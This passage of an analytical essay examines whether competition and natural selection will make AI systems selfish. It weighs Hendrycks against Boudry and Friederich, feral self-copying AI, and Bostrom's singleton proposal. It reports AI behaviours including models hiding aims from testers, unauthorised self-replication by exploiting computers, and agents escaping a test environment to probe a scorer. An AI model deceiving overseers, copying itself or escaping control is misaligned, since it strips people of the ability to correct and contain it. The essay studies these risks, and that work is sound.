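| Inheritance | From one or a few parents | Also from unrelated models, as companies borrow each other's methods |
| Intelligence | Plays no part | People plan the changes and choose the survivors |

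AI companies borrow from one another, so the lineages of their systems mix. Boudry and Friederich argue that this weakens selection, as it did in the hypothetical data centre once programs could switch to a rival's method.

They also ask where the mutations in AI evolution would come from, and criticize Hendrycks for not answering. Since checksums and spare copies can make random errors extremely rare, nearly all the differences between AI systems will come from changes that people or AIs make on purpose. Like aircraft designers, engineers can partly predict the effects of such changes, so they can skip the many small steps that blind evolution needs.

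Intelligence can steer evolution by planning the variations or by choosing which ones survive. Boudry and Friederich think the choice of survivors matters more. Even if engineers altered models at random, they could keep only the obedient ones. Boudry and Friederich call such a process less Darwinian, but it isn't necessarily slower or weaker, since breeders can select very severely. Breeders also decide which traits are linked to fitness, so the traits that usually survive in the wild are a poor guide to which will survive under breeding.

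### Domesticated and feral lineages

Biologists usually call animals domesticated if people control their reproduction, and feral if they have escaped that control. House cats are a borderline case, since most of them choose their own mates. By this test, AI systems are domesticated, because people decide which models to build, release and withdraw. GPT-5, for example, exists because OpenAI decided to build it, not because GPT-4 outcompeted other language models and reproduced.

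*The Selfish Machine* argues that Hendrycks switches between two meanings of natural selection. He shows that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, which cover selective breeding as well as selection in the wild. He then predicts that AIs will be selfish, but selfishness is typical only of undirected selection. Breeders have made many kinds of dogs meek and obedient, mostly by killing aggressive animals or keeping them from breeding, though they have also made some fighting dogs vicious. The paper stresses that domesticated AIs aren't necessarily safe, since an army could breed AIs for killing while fully controlling their reproduction.

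This objection succeeds against the claim that selfishness follows from Lewontin's conditions. It doesn't fully answer Hendrycks's point about competition, because a breeder who has to outsell other breeders can't choose traits freely. But competition doesn't necessarily reward selfishness. Boudry and Friederich cite aviation, which has become much safer while airlines compete for passengers who want to fly safely. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed security failures that helped to bankrupt the company. Nuclear power has also become safer, although its early critics expected competition to erode safety standards.

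Airlines have a special reason to care about safety because their customers are on the plane. An AI system may harm people who aren't its customers, and its customers may not notice the harm for years. Boudry and Friederich also acknowledge that general-purpose AI can fail in far more ways than a reactor can, and that its makers don't understand its inner workings. They argue that neither difference gives selfish AIs an advantage, since breeders produced tame animals without knowing about DNA. But crop breeders were sometimes surprised by their results, and potato breeding has repeatedly produced poisonous varieties.

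A selector can also act only on what it can see. In some rice fields, a weed called barnyard grass has come to look like rice because for centuries farmers pulled up the plants they could tell apart from the crop. Neither the farmers nor the grass intended this. Boudry and Friederich could call the grass undomesticated, since the farmers didn't control its reproduction. But a company that can judge its models only by their behaviour in tests has similarly incomplete control over what it breeds.

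The problem could be worse for AIs, since a clever model may know what its makers are looking for and hide its real aims. Boudry and Friederich answer that this argument is close to circular, because it assumes the selfishness that selection was supposed to explain. They add that the scenario would be Darwinian only if selfishness built up over many generations and the designers failed to select against it.

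Their demand for a gradual build-up is reasonable, but testing can favour well-hidden faults even if no model intends to deceive. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 candidate models have a harmful habit, and that tests catch 95 of those. The share of models with the habit falls from 10 per cent to under 0.6 per cent among those that pass, but the tests can't detect any of the five remaining cases. If the makers build the next generation from the models that passed, the faults that carry over will be the kind the tests miss. These faults will stay rare, though, unless the habit also makes a model more popular.

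Boudry and Friederich also concede that blind selection could take hold if AIs started to copy themselves without human supervision, as computer viruses do, and if their copies varied. They agree with Hendrycks that this would be a grave danger, and they can't rule out that someone will cause it by accident or on purpose.

Even then, they doubt that selection would stay blind, because intelligent AIs might plan their own evolution. They ask why superintelligent beings would submit to a "bumbling process" when they could design themselves. Atkins made a very similar argument in 2000. Both arguments have the same gap, because a mind that fully controls its own design still doesn't control how many copies its rivals make.

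### Evolvable AI

In April 2026, the theoretical biologist Eörs Szathmáry, the virus researcher Viktor Müller and the AI researcher Luc Steels argued in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that AI might soon escape domestication. Their abstract, which appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution*, defines evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. These closely match domesticated and feral lineages.

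A "major transition" is a change in how living things store and pass on information, such as the origin of multicellular life. Szathmáry, who wrote the standard book on the subject with John Maynard Smith, warns in a statement by the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research that evolvable AI might replace or at least dominate humans in a new major transition. According to the statement, such AI could inherit acquired traits and improve itself by design, without waiting for useful mutations. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares this to bacteria picking up antibiotic resistance genes from unrelated bacteria. A language model might predict which functions it needs to survive, then find code that provides them.

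The three biologists and AI researchers think the point at which AI becomes able to evolve greater complexity may matter more than human-level intelligence, which they call an "arbitrary threshold". Most of their comments on timing appear in passages that Boudry quotes and answers in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* Boudry agrees that the debate has neglected evolution. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, a magazine version of his essay from May 2026, describes selection as a proven way to produce selfish and aggressive creatures. But he disputes that current research is bringing AI close to evolving this way.

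One example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which keeps an archive of programming agents. It picks an agent, has a language model write a modified version and tests the result on programming tasks. The agents also get better at modifying agents. The scientists see this as a step towards an ecosystem, but Boudry points out that people wrote the tests and so still decide what counts as success.

He is right, but controlling the tests doesn't guarantee control over the outcome. When Hintze selected for fast training, he got a mutant that couldn't reproduce. The Darwin Gödel Machine's programming tests are much better measures than training speed, but its agents can also gain offspring from anything that raises their scores.

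### Capability, motives and tests

The three scientists think the example of farm animals is falsely reassuring. People have bred animals for traits such as fur colour and milk, which don't affect how easy the animals are to control. But people will select AIs for intelligence, and superior intelligence is what lets us control animals. Boudry replies that chess computers have become far better than any grandmaster and are no harder to control.

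Chess computers show that greater ability doesn't automatically bring a wish to dominate, but the scientists were worried about whether people could stop a system that misbehaved. A chess program can't use its skill to get around its operator, but a model that people select for programming and planning might use those skills to do so. Controlling such models therefore becomes harder even if their motives stay the same.

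The scientists also object that nobody is in charge of breeding. When a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy and alter the model, and different users may select for engagement, evading filters or skill in attacking computers. Boudry answers that medieval farmers had no central breeding programme either. He expects breeders with different tastes to produce many kinds of AI, as they did with dogs, making it less likely that all AIs become selfish. He holds people responsible when they breed AIs for harm.

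But if people breed a thousand AI lineages for different purposes, one that spreads without permission could be enough to create the danger, even if the others don't become selfish. Its victims would suffer much the same harm whether a criminal or natural selection had given it that ability.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, add that testers of complex AI will have to judge it by its behaviour, and so may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, replies that dog breeders also worked this way for thousands of years. The comparison is weak because an AI model can perform far more tasks than a dog has encounters with people. A dog that bites once in a million encounters will probably never bite anyone. If a model fails dangerously once in a million tasks and performs a billion tasks a day, it will fail about 1,000 times daily, yet a test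 of 100,000 tasks has a 90 per cent chance of showing no failure.

In biology, deception spreads because it benefits the deceiver's genes. Boudry's main answer is that a language model in use has no such stake in deception, because its future copies don't depend on whether it deceives anyone. A model that writes threats is continuing a kind of story it learned from human texts, much as it might write a love letter. He quotes the AI researcher Eric Drexler, who observes that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, not on whole systems that struggle to survive.

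This describes a single running copy well, since it usually leaves nothing to its successors, but it is less convincing for a line of models. If users prefer a flattering model, its maker may keep it and train the next one to behave similarly, so the flattery affects what gets copied. Boudry himself writes that current selection makes AIs obedient and helpful, even sycophantic. Such flattery requires no wish to survive, and a model's makers can try to train it out. But it fits Hendrycks's prediction that seeming useful would be an advantage.

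### If some AIs went feral

The two sides are closest on what would happen if AIs began to copy themselves in the wild. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-copying agents and thinks that some will probably get loose eventually, by accident or through malice. He also accepts the scientists' warning that incomplete attempts to destroy them would favour those hardest to destroy, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Speed would add to the problem, because a program that doubled its numbers every 80 seconds could take about nine minutes to recover from losing 99 per cent of its copies, if it still had machines to spread to.

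Boudry still doubts that this would be the end of the world. Hackers and antivirus companies have fought for decades without a catastrophe, parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, and well-behaved AIs could help hunt down feral ones. He thinks a feral AI could win permanently only if it improved so fast that nobody had time to respond.

The comparison with parasites is less reassuring than Boudry suggests. A parasite that kills all its hosts usually dies too, which limits the damage a surviving lineage can do. The same limit would apply to feral AIs for as long as they needed people to keep their machines and electricity running. But AIs that could run power stations and factories themselves would be competitors, and competitors do drive each other extinct. Boudry concedes that humans wiped out many large animals in the Ice Age, but expects that feral AIs would face domesticated AIs as well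 as us. His conclusion therefore relies heavily on the domesticated AIs being reliable and at least as capable as the feral ones.

Müller and colleagues had asked whether a "Wuhan moment" was approaching. Boudry objected that the virus behind Covid-19 came from a lineage shaped by natural selection in the wild over a very long time, while AIs have been domesticated throughout their history. Müller and colleagues replied that their point was about regulation, because people had known how new animal diseases could reach humans and could have controlled those routes more strictly. They argued that the stakes are too high to wait for certainty. Boudry answered that excessive caution also causes deaths, citing the opposition to nuclear power and to genetically modified rice with added vitamin A.

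### Who copies AI systems today?

People and companies mostly decide which AI systems get copied. A company chooses which models to train and release, and its software starts and stops copies as customers need them. Once a company has published a model's weights, it can't control who copies them, but somebody still has to download the file and pay for the hardware. On this point, present facts support Boudry and Friederich's view over Hendrycks's. Even if competition forces companies to choose certain traits, those are the traits that buyers and regulators reward, which currently include obedience.

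How fast AI could evolve depends on what counts as a generation. Hendrycks expects that millions or billions of AI generations could pass in a human lifetime. A company may well start millions of copies of a model in a day, but if their weights are identical, selection can't favor one over another. New versions differ in ways their successors inherit, but they take months to develop. If a company releases three a year and picks the best of 1,000 candidates each time, selection adds about ten bits of information per generation, or 300 bits in a decade, and designers contribute far more. Agents like those in the Darwin Gödel Machine can have much shorter generations, because their code changes while the large model underneath stays the same.

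Boudry thinks selfish drives would take thousands of generations of blind selection to evolve, or, in his later essay, perhaps millions. He gives no calculation, and the number depends on how much has to change. In Hintze's experiment, two mutations in 16 generations turned a poor copier into a good one. A capable language model already has many of the skills a feral replicator would need, because it learned programming and planning in training. Boudry's comparison with the Covid virus overlooks this, since training in a laboratory can produce some of the kinds of abilities that the virus had to evolve in bats. Boudry is right that training need not produce a drive to spread, but a person could supply that goal in a one-sentence instruction.

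There is already some evidence that AI systems can copy themselves without permission. Müller and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which AI systems replicated themselves without being explicitly told to, and a 2026 study in which language models copied themselves onto other computers by exploiting weaknesses in them. These abilities didn't arise through evolution, as Müller and colleagues acknowledge, but they could make feral evolution possible.

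The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests individual skills needed for self-replication, such as renting computers, obtaining a model's weights and keeping a copy running. In results it published in 2025, leading models could do many of these things under controlled conditions and were improving quickly. They had more trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would last. These results are from older models, so they are better evidence of the trend than of what models can do now.

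In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A commenter under *What Does AI Want?* saw this as replication and self-preservation, and as proof that the boundary between domesticated and feral had collapsed. The research group METR, which investigated, reported that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the test's scorer worked. The escape weakens Boudry's claim that AIs have been under "total domestication", because the agents clearly escaped control for a time. But an escape starts a feral lineage only if the agents leave working copies outside and those copies make more copies that inherit their differences.

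Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators can't use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. They propose assessing the whole system around a model, since a model that can't evolve alone might evolve as part of a system that stores, alters and copies agents. Useful measurements would include the share of copies that start without human approval and how closely copies resemble their parents.

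If a lineage did go feral, it would at first keep the habits its makers had trained into it. One of Boudry's readers noted that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than to bite them. How long such habits last depends on how much they hinder replication. If copies that had lost these habits spread as fast as the unpoliced rule-breakers in the earlier example of a large AI, they would make up half the population after about 1,400 periods, which is nearly four years if a period is a day and about two months if it is an hour.

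## Could coordination stop the competition?

A feral AI could outgrow well-behaved ones only if nobody stopped it. Metzger, who compared selection to gravitation, included limited resources and "multiple competing actors" among the conditions for selection. If one decision-maker controls all the hardware, it has no rival whose methods could replace its own. Programs may still compete on that hardware, and the decision-maker has to police them, but it sets the terms of their competition.

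A sole ruler also has no rival to replace it if it makes bad decisions, so it could get steadily worse, like the programs in Harris's unbranched tree.

An agreement among many rivals can stop selection on one trait while selection on other traits continues. Suppose some lineages let their programs spend a tenth of their time on leisure, and grow more slowly as a result. If every lineage has to allow the same leisure, it no longer affects relative growth, though the lineages can still compete to design the best computers. But selection against leisure resumes if even one lineage is outside the agreement.

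### Bostrom's two futures

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described two ways competition might remove everything people value even while intelligence and complexity kept increasing.

In the first scenario, uploads start to rent parts of minds. An upload rents an arithmetic module to do its accounts, and later rents others to choose its words and run its life. Modules that follow a common standard work together better and earn more, so uploads that prefer to do their own thinking gradually lose out. Eventually there may be no complete human-like minds left. If the systems that replace them aren't conscious, this rich and technically advanced society will contain nobody who can benefit from it.

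In the second, the workers remain conscious but have no time for jokes, friendship or art, because the fittest minds do only dull, repetitive work.

Bostrom claimed only that we have no strong reason to rule out either future, not that either was likely. He allowed that human-like minds might prove efficient, for example if a mathematics module works well only with a language module tailored to it. He was less hopeful that play would survive as a way of showing off. Peacocks grow extravagant tails because peahens can't inspect their health directly, but a program could let an auditor examine its code, which would probably use fewer resources than showing off.

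The first future would also require consciousness to make minds less efficient. In October 2004, in the SL4 thread *Re: The Future of Human Evolution*, Michael Wilson argued that it does. He thought human-like experience depends on having a poor view of one's own mind, so a mind built around it would always be less efficient than one designed purely for good reasoning. Jeff Medina, another list member, had seen no advantage in removing experience, since blind people aren't fitter than sighted ones. Medina's comparison is weak because blind people lose information, whereas Wilson's efficient reasoners would have more of it. But Wilson had no evidence either, and without a theory of consciousness we can't calculate its effect on efficiency.

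### Why exact copying doesn't solve the problem

Like Atkins, Bostrom expected copying errors to be negligible. But new types could arise when uploads combined modules in new ways, or as they learned and matured. To prevent that, a society might have to ban experiments and stay the same for ever, which he thought undesirable in itself.

Exact copying also doesn't eliminate types that exist at the start. Bostrom was sure that some people alive today would upload themselves, make many copies and give up leisure if it increased their fitness. In the SL4 thread, for example, Sebastian Hagen wrote that turning himself into an "All-Work-And-No-Fun" mind might be among the first things he would do after uploading.

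Bostrom therefore proposed to change which traits are fit. He called agents "eudaemonic" if they stay conscious and do some things for their own sake. Banning their competitors would be expensive, since the competitors would do much of the useful work, so he preferred to tax them and subsidise the eudaemonic agents. Suppose both groups own the same amount of hardware, and the competitors' holdings grow by 10 per cent per period while the eudaemonic agents' grow by 8 per cent. Taxing the competitors 1 per cent of their holdings and paying it to the eudaemonic agents brings both growth rates to 9 per cent. Selection between the groups then stops, and the competitors still do their work.

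He doubted that voluntary spending would be enough. The competitors might steal the eudaemonic agents' property or get governments to pass laws in their own favour. The eudaemonic agents' values might change over time. And if a million people want such minds to exist in the distant future, each may leave the others to pay for them.

If property is secure, the eudaemonic agents could survive without declining in number while their share of the population and of all wealth shrinks. Bostrom counted this as a disaster too, because their rivals would use up unclaimed space and energy that could have supported better lives. Someone who cares only about the survival of existing minds could reject this value judgement.

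### Why one society can't do it alone

The taxed society in the example grows by 9 per cent per period. Suppose a neighbour that starts at the same size has only the hard workers and grows by 10 per cent. After 100 periods, the taxed society has 29 per cent of their combined hardware, and after 500 it has 1 per cent. If the neighbour's economy doubled every month, 500 periods would take less than six years.

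So a society can control selection among its own members and still lose out to other societies. Bostrom adds that a government that expects to fall behind may abolish its tax at once, before it is overrun. Sotala (2012) similarly worries in *Technology will destroy human nature* that if regulation can't stop people from developing superintelligent AI, it may also fail to ensure that safe AIs prevail, because AIs that don't have to respect human life and property may win. He compares the unconstrained AIs to Spiegelman's monsters, strands of virus RNA that lost most of their genes in a test tube because shorter strands copied faster.

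Bostrom concluded that only a singleton could control evolution. It would need to have no external competitors and to regulate its internal affairs so that no group inside it could overthrow its constitution. He thought very different arrangements could meet these conditions, including a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance of leading powers, or even a shared moral code that provided for its own enforcement.

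Bostrom's broad definition of a singleton makes his conclusion easier to accept but less informative. A treaty that only protected everyone's property would count as a singleton if it covered everyone and nobody could break it. Bostrom also describes how a singleton might emerge from a war over resources. Eudaemonic agents could join the winning alliance, and they would be safe from then on if minds could bind themselves permanently to an alliance by having their motives inspected and fixed in place. He thought creating a singleton directly would be less wasteful.

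In the SL4 thread, Hagen objected that inefficiency might not matter between civilisations, since one would probably reach superintelligence long before the other. The example gives this some support, since a millionfold head start would keep the taxed society ahead for about 1,500 periods, perhaps long enough to claim everything within reach. Wilson replied that the competition to worry about was inside a single civilisation. He thought it would continue even under a "Sysop", an AI that stops minds from harming one another, unless minds with subjective experience were kept apart from those without it. If he is right, keeping the peace would not be enough, which is why Bostrom wanted the tax.

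### Groups of identical copies

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) asks what happens when uploads cooperate with their own copies. He defines a superorganism as a group of related uploads who are ready to sacrifice themselves for their shared aims.

Such a group could be very productive. It could save an upload's state when the upload was rested and alert, start a copy from that state for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks having a worker at its best for every task might multiply output severalfold. The group could also try different teaching methods on a million copies, keep the best pupils as the template for the next generation, and delete the rest, though an upload that cared mainly about itself would try to escape.

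Shulman thinks some people already have views that would suit members of a superorganism. In a survey, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that you would survive if a machine destroyed your body and built an identical one elsewhere. He notes that the question covers only someone's own successor, while a superorganism's members would also have to die for copies that branched off earlier. But even a selfish original has a reason to encourage its copies to make such sacrifices for each other. If A makes B and C and cares about them equally, A will want B and C to care about each other.

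Deletion also keeps the members' values alike, because the group can replace copies with fresh ones before experience changes their loyalties.

The Price equation helps show why exact copying makes such groups stronger. In a hypothetical example with three groups of 100 programs each, every member of the first group accepts deletion when the group needs it, half the members of the second do, and none of the third do. A group doubles in size if all its members accept, grows by half if half do, and stays the same size if none do. In the mixed group, members that refuse leave 25 per cent more copies than those that accept.

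| Group | Size after one period | Members that accept deletion, before | Members that accept deletion, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accept | 200 | 100% | 100% |
| Half accept | 150 | 50% | 44% |
| None accept | 100 | 0% | 0% |
| Total | 450 | 50% | 59% |

The rise of 9 points has two parts. Selection between groups adds about 11 points because groups with more members willing to be deleted grow faster. Selection within the mixed group takes away about 2 points, and if this continues, members that refuse deletion will take over the group, much as cheats invaded the cooperating groups in Tierra. The first group doesn't have this problem because all its members are the same type, so selection has nothing to act on within it. Its members stay willing to be deleted as long as copying stays exact.

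In 2000, Atkins asked whether local groups cooperate only to compete with other groups. Shulman's answer would be close to yes if there were no larger authority. When wages barely cover hardware costs, even a modest productivity gain lets one lineage outbid the others for hardware. A country could ban superorganisms, but if the economy doubled every few weeks, another country that allowed them might soon be powerful enough to disarm the rest.

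Cooperation within groups could also make war more likely. Shulman imagines two powers, either of which could destroy the other with a surprise attack but would lose 90 per cent of its inhabitants to retaliation. People who want to live would find that prospect terrible, but a superorganism might regard the deaths as ordinary deletion on a larger scale, since the survivors could restore their numbers in fewer than four doublings.

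### Can costly values hold their share?

The more that good values would lose without a singleton, the more one is needed. Christiano argued that altruists can compete by gathering resources first, like everyone else who plans far ahead. Tomasik (2013), in *The Future of Darwinism*, finds it plausible that some altruism would survive this way, but he doubts that patience gives altruists much of an advantage, because egoists who expect to live for billions of years will be equally patient. He also expects rich egoists to invest in AI companies.

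Tomasik expects agents to keep cooperating with others who can return the favour, because this benefits them, whereas compassion for the powerless brings no such benefit. He guesses that altruists will remain a minority, roughly as they are among powerful people today. He bases this guess on the present without calculating selection pressures, but argues that theoretical arguments about such a distant future are often too weak to justify expecting a dramatic change.

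In a July 2025 lecture, *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, Carlsmith distinguished who does the work from whose values the work serves. Parents can hire a guard to protect their children, and people might similarly have AIs earn money and fight wars for them. Biological humans could then become useless as workers while human values stayed competitive.

Carlsmith then distinguished two problems that writers often confuse. In an arms race, all sides might prefer to have fewer weapons, so an enforceable agreement would benefit everyone. But an agreement may be impossible if some agents want what the others are trying to avoid. He gave the example of "locusts", agents that want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible.

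Suppose burning a galaxy would get colonists to the next one slightly faster. An agent that wants to fill space with paperclips would sign a treaty against this, because a burned galaxy can't be made into paperclips. A locust, which wants to burn galaxies, would have no reason to sign.

Good agents may also be at a disadvantage because they stop to think before they act, refuse to lie, or have fragile humans to protect. A questioner pointed out that bad agents may have similar scruples or weaknesses. Carlsmith conceded that choosing the worst rival from all possible value systems was slightly unfair. Whether locusts ever appear depends on how many kinds of agent people create and how strongly competition favours agents that value growth for its own sake.

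He allowed that a world of locusts might have some value. They would need great intelligence to build spaceships and defeat other intelligent beings, and any mind that can reflect on itself might be conscious. But he thought such a world was likely enough to be terrible that people shouldn't risk it. He concluded that the best futures probably require preventing or limiting a good deal of competition, at least from locusts.

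### Catching those who cheat

An agreement does little good if the parties can secretly break it. Shulman suggests using copies as inspectors. Suppose two countries, each governed by its own superorganism, agree not to develop a dangerous technology. Copies from both superorganisms join every inspection team, and the team runs inside a program with public code that protects it from tampering. All its members see the same evidence, and each can independently report a violation. Their messages to the outside are short and public, which makes secrets hard to smuggle out. The team regularly returns to an earlier saved state and forgets what it has seen, so a country could let it into secret laboratories at little risk.

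Making inspectors forget everything is a clever way to keep them from spying, but it means they can't learn from experience. Someone has to update their saved state as methods of cheating improve, and both sides have to check each update. Copies also share weaknesses, so a trick that fools one inspector will probably fool all the others from the same lineage.

The faster a secret project can grow, the better inspectors need to be at finding it. A project that starts with a millionth of the world's hardware and doubles every month would catch up with the rest of the world in about 20 months, if the rest stayed the same size. If inspectors have a 10 per cent chance of finding it each month, it has about a 12 per cent chance of staying hidden that long. If they have a 30 per cent chance each month, that falls to less than 1 in 1,000. The project would also get harder to hide as it grew, and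 even a millionth of the world's present energy supply is 19 megawatts.

Inspectors wouldn't have time to catch software that copied itself onto existing computers every 80 seconds. The computers themselves would have to block unauthorised copies from running.

### Settlements separated by light years

Neither inspectors nor orders can travel faster than light. If settlers at the nearest star, 4.2 light years away, broke the law, the news would take 4.2 years to arrive, and any response would take at least as long. In those 8.4 years, an economy that doubled every month could double 100 times if it didn't run out of matter first. The settlement would therefore need its own police, and the singleton would have to trust them.

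Bostrom proposes giving all colonists a fundamental desire to obey the singleton's basic laws. One law would require that the colonists' descendants share this desire, and another would require stricter checks on new colonists as technology improves. The chance of disobedience would then approach zero. If the singleton couldn't yet make colonists reliably obedient, it could postpone colonisation until it could.

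But the chance has to fall quickly, because the number of settlements keeps rising. Suppose that colonists spread in all directions, in waves, and that the number of settlements founded in wave $n$ is proportional to $n^2$. If each settlement's chance of disobeying falls only as $1/n^3$, the expected number of disobedient settlements still grows without limit:

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} n^2\cdot\frac{1}{n^3}=\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{n}=\infty$$

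If it falls as $1/n^4$, the total stays finite. In practice, the number of stars within reach is finite but very large. For a 99 per cent chance that none of 100 billion settlements disobeys, each one's chance of disobeying must be about one in 10 trillion. This assumes that settlements fail independently, but if all the colonists share a flaw in the way their obedience works, they may all disobey together.

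A single disobedient settlement needn't be a catastrophe. If law-abiding settlements already own all the stars around it, it can expand only by conquest. One commenter on Carlsmith's lecture thought defence was about 80 per cent likely to be easier than attack in space. Targets are far apart and hard to reach, so whoever arrives first could protect a place with a small part of its resources. The commenter therefore estimated that leaving locusts completely alone would lose only about 20 per cent of the future's value. These numbers are guesses, and the commenter admitted that the most efficient giant structures might be easy targets.

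Easy defence has a disadvantage too, because nobody could invade a settlement to stop it torturing its own inhabitants. Defence might also be useless against someone who wanted to destroy everything. Commenters worried about vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space that would spread outwards and wipe out everything in its path. If someone could trigger it, one disobedient settlement might be enough to destroy the others.

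A singleton also can't regulate aliens. Asked about this, Carlsmith agreed that a civilisation that had limited its own competitiveness would lose to aliens that had only maximised their power, or would end up in a wasteful arms race with them. He guessed that life is so rare that we will never meet aliens.

### How much power is too much?

Bostrom thought a singleton might need to do very little. It could allow all kinds of experiments because it could step in later if something went wrong. But to stop software that spreads quickly, the singleton would need control over what almost every computer runs. If minds are programs, it could use the same control to switch off anyone who opposed it.

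Bostrom acknowledged that a singleton might increase the risk of a permanent, worldwide oppressive regime. Shulman describes how a superorganism could run such a regime by assigning a loyal copy to watch every other resident and regularly replacing the watchers from saved copies so that their loyalty never weakened. Past dictators, by contrast, had to rely on soldiers and police who might change their minds. He points out that the same watchers could enforce a liberal democratic constitution, but whoever controlled the saved copies could decide whether they enforced the constitution or the oppressive regime.

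Carlsmith compares this kind of control to Cronus, the Greek god who ate his children to keep them from overthrowing him. He also worries about a singleton that is merely incompetent, or that protects itself like a monopoly by keeping out anything new. Tomasik argues that suffering might continue without competition. A singleton could run simulations of evolving animals, or use minds that learn through something like pain.

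If unchecked competition and permanent tyranny would be equally bad, a singleton is worth creating only if it is less likely to become a tyranny than competition is to destroy what we value. Nobody has a reliable estimate of either probability. One reason to wait is that competitors who live close together can still form a singleton later, whereas a stable tyranny might never end. But once colonists have left in many directions, it may be impossible to bring them all into an agreement. Selection also continues during the wait, and Shulman fears that the uploads who eventually form a singleton may have quite inhuman values by then. He therefore recommends choosing and testing the first uploads carefully for benevolence.

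One way to limit the danger is to give the singleton only a few rules to enforce. A member of Carlsmith's audience suggested allowing all values except those of locusts. But an agent that gathers resources for some distant purpose behaves much like one that only wants to grow, so enforcing this ban would require inspecting everyone's motives. Limits on the number of copies or on launches into space would be less intrusive, because inspectors would only need to know how many copies were running and which ships had left. These limits would slow down harmless agents as well as locusts. Wilson responded to complaints about lost efficiency by asking "what's the hurry?" when competition is already under control.
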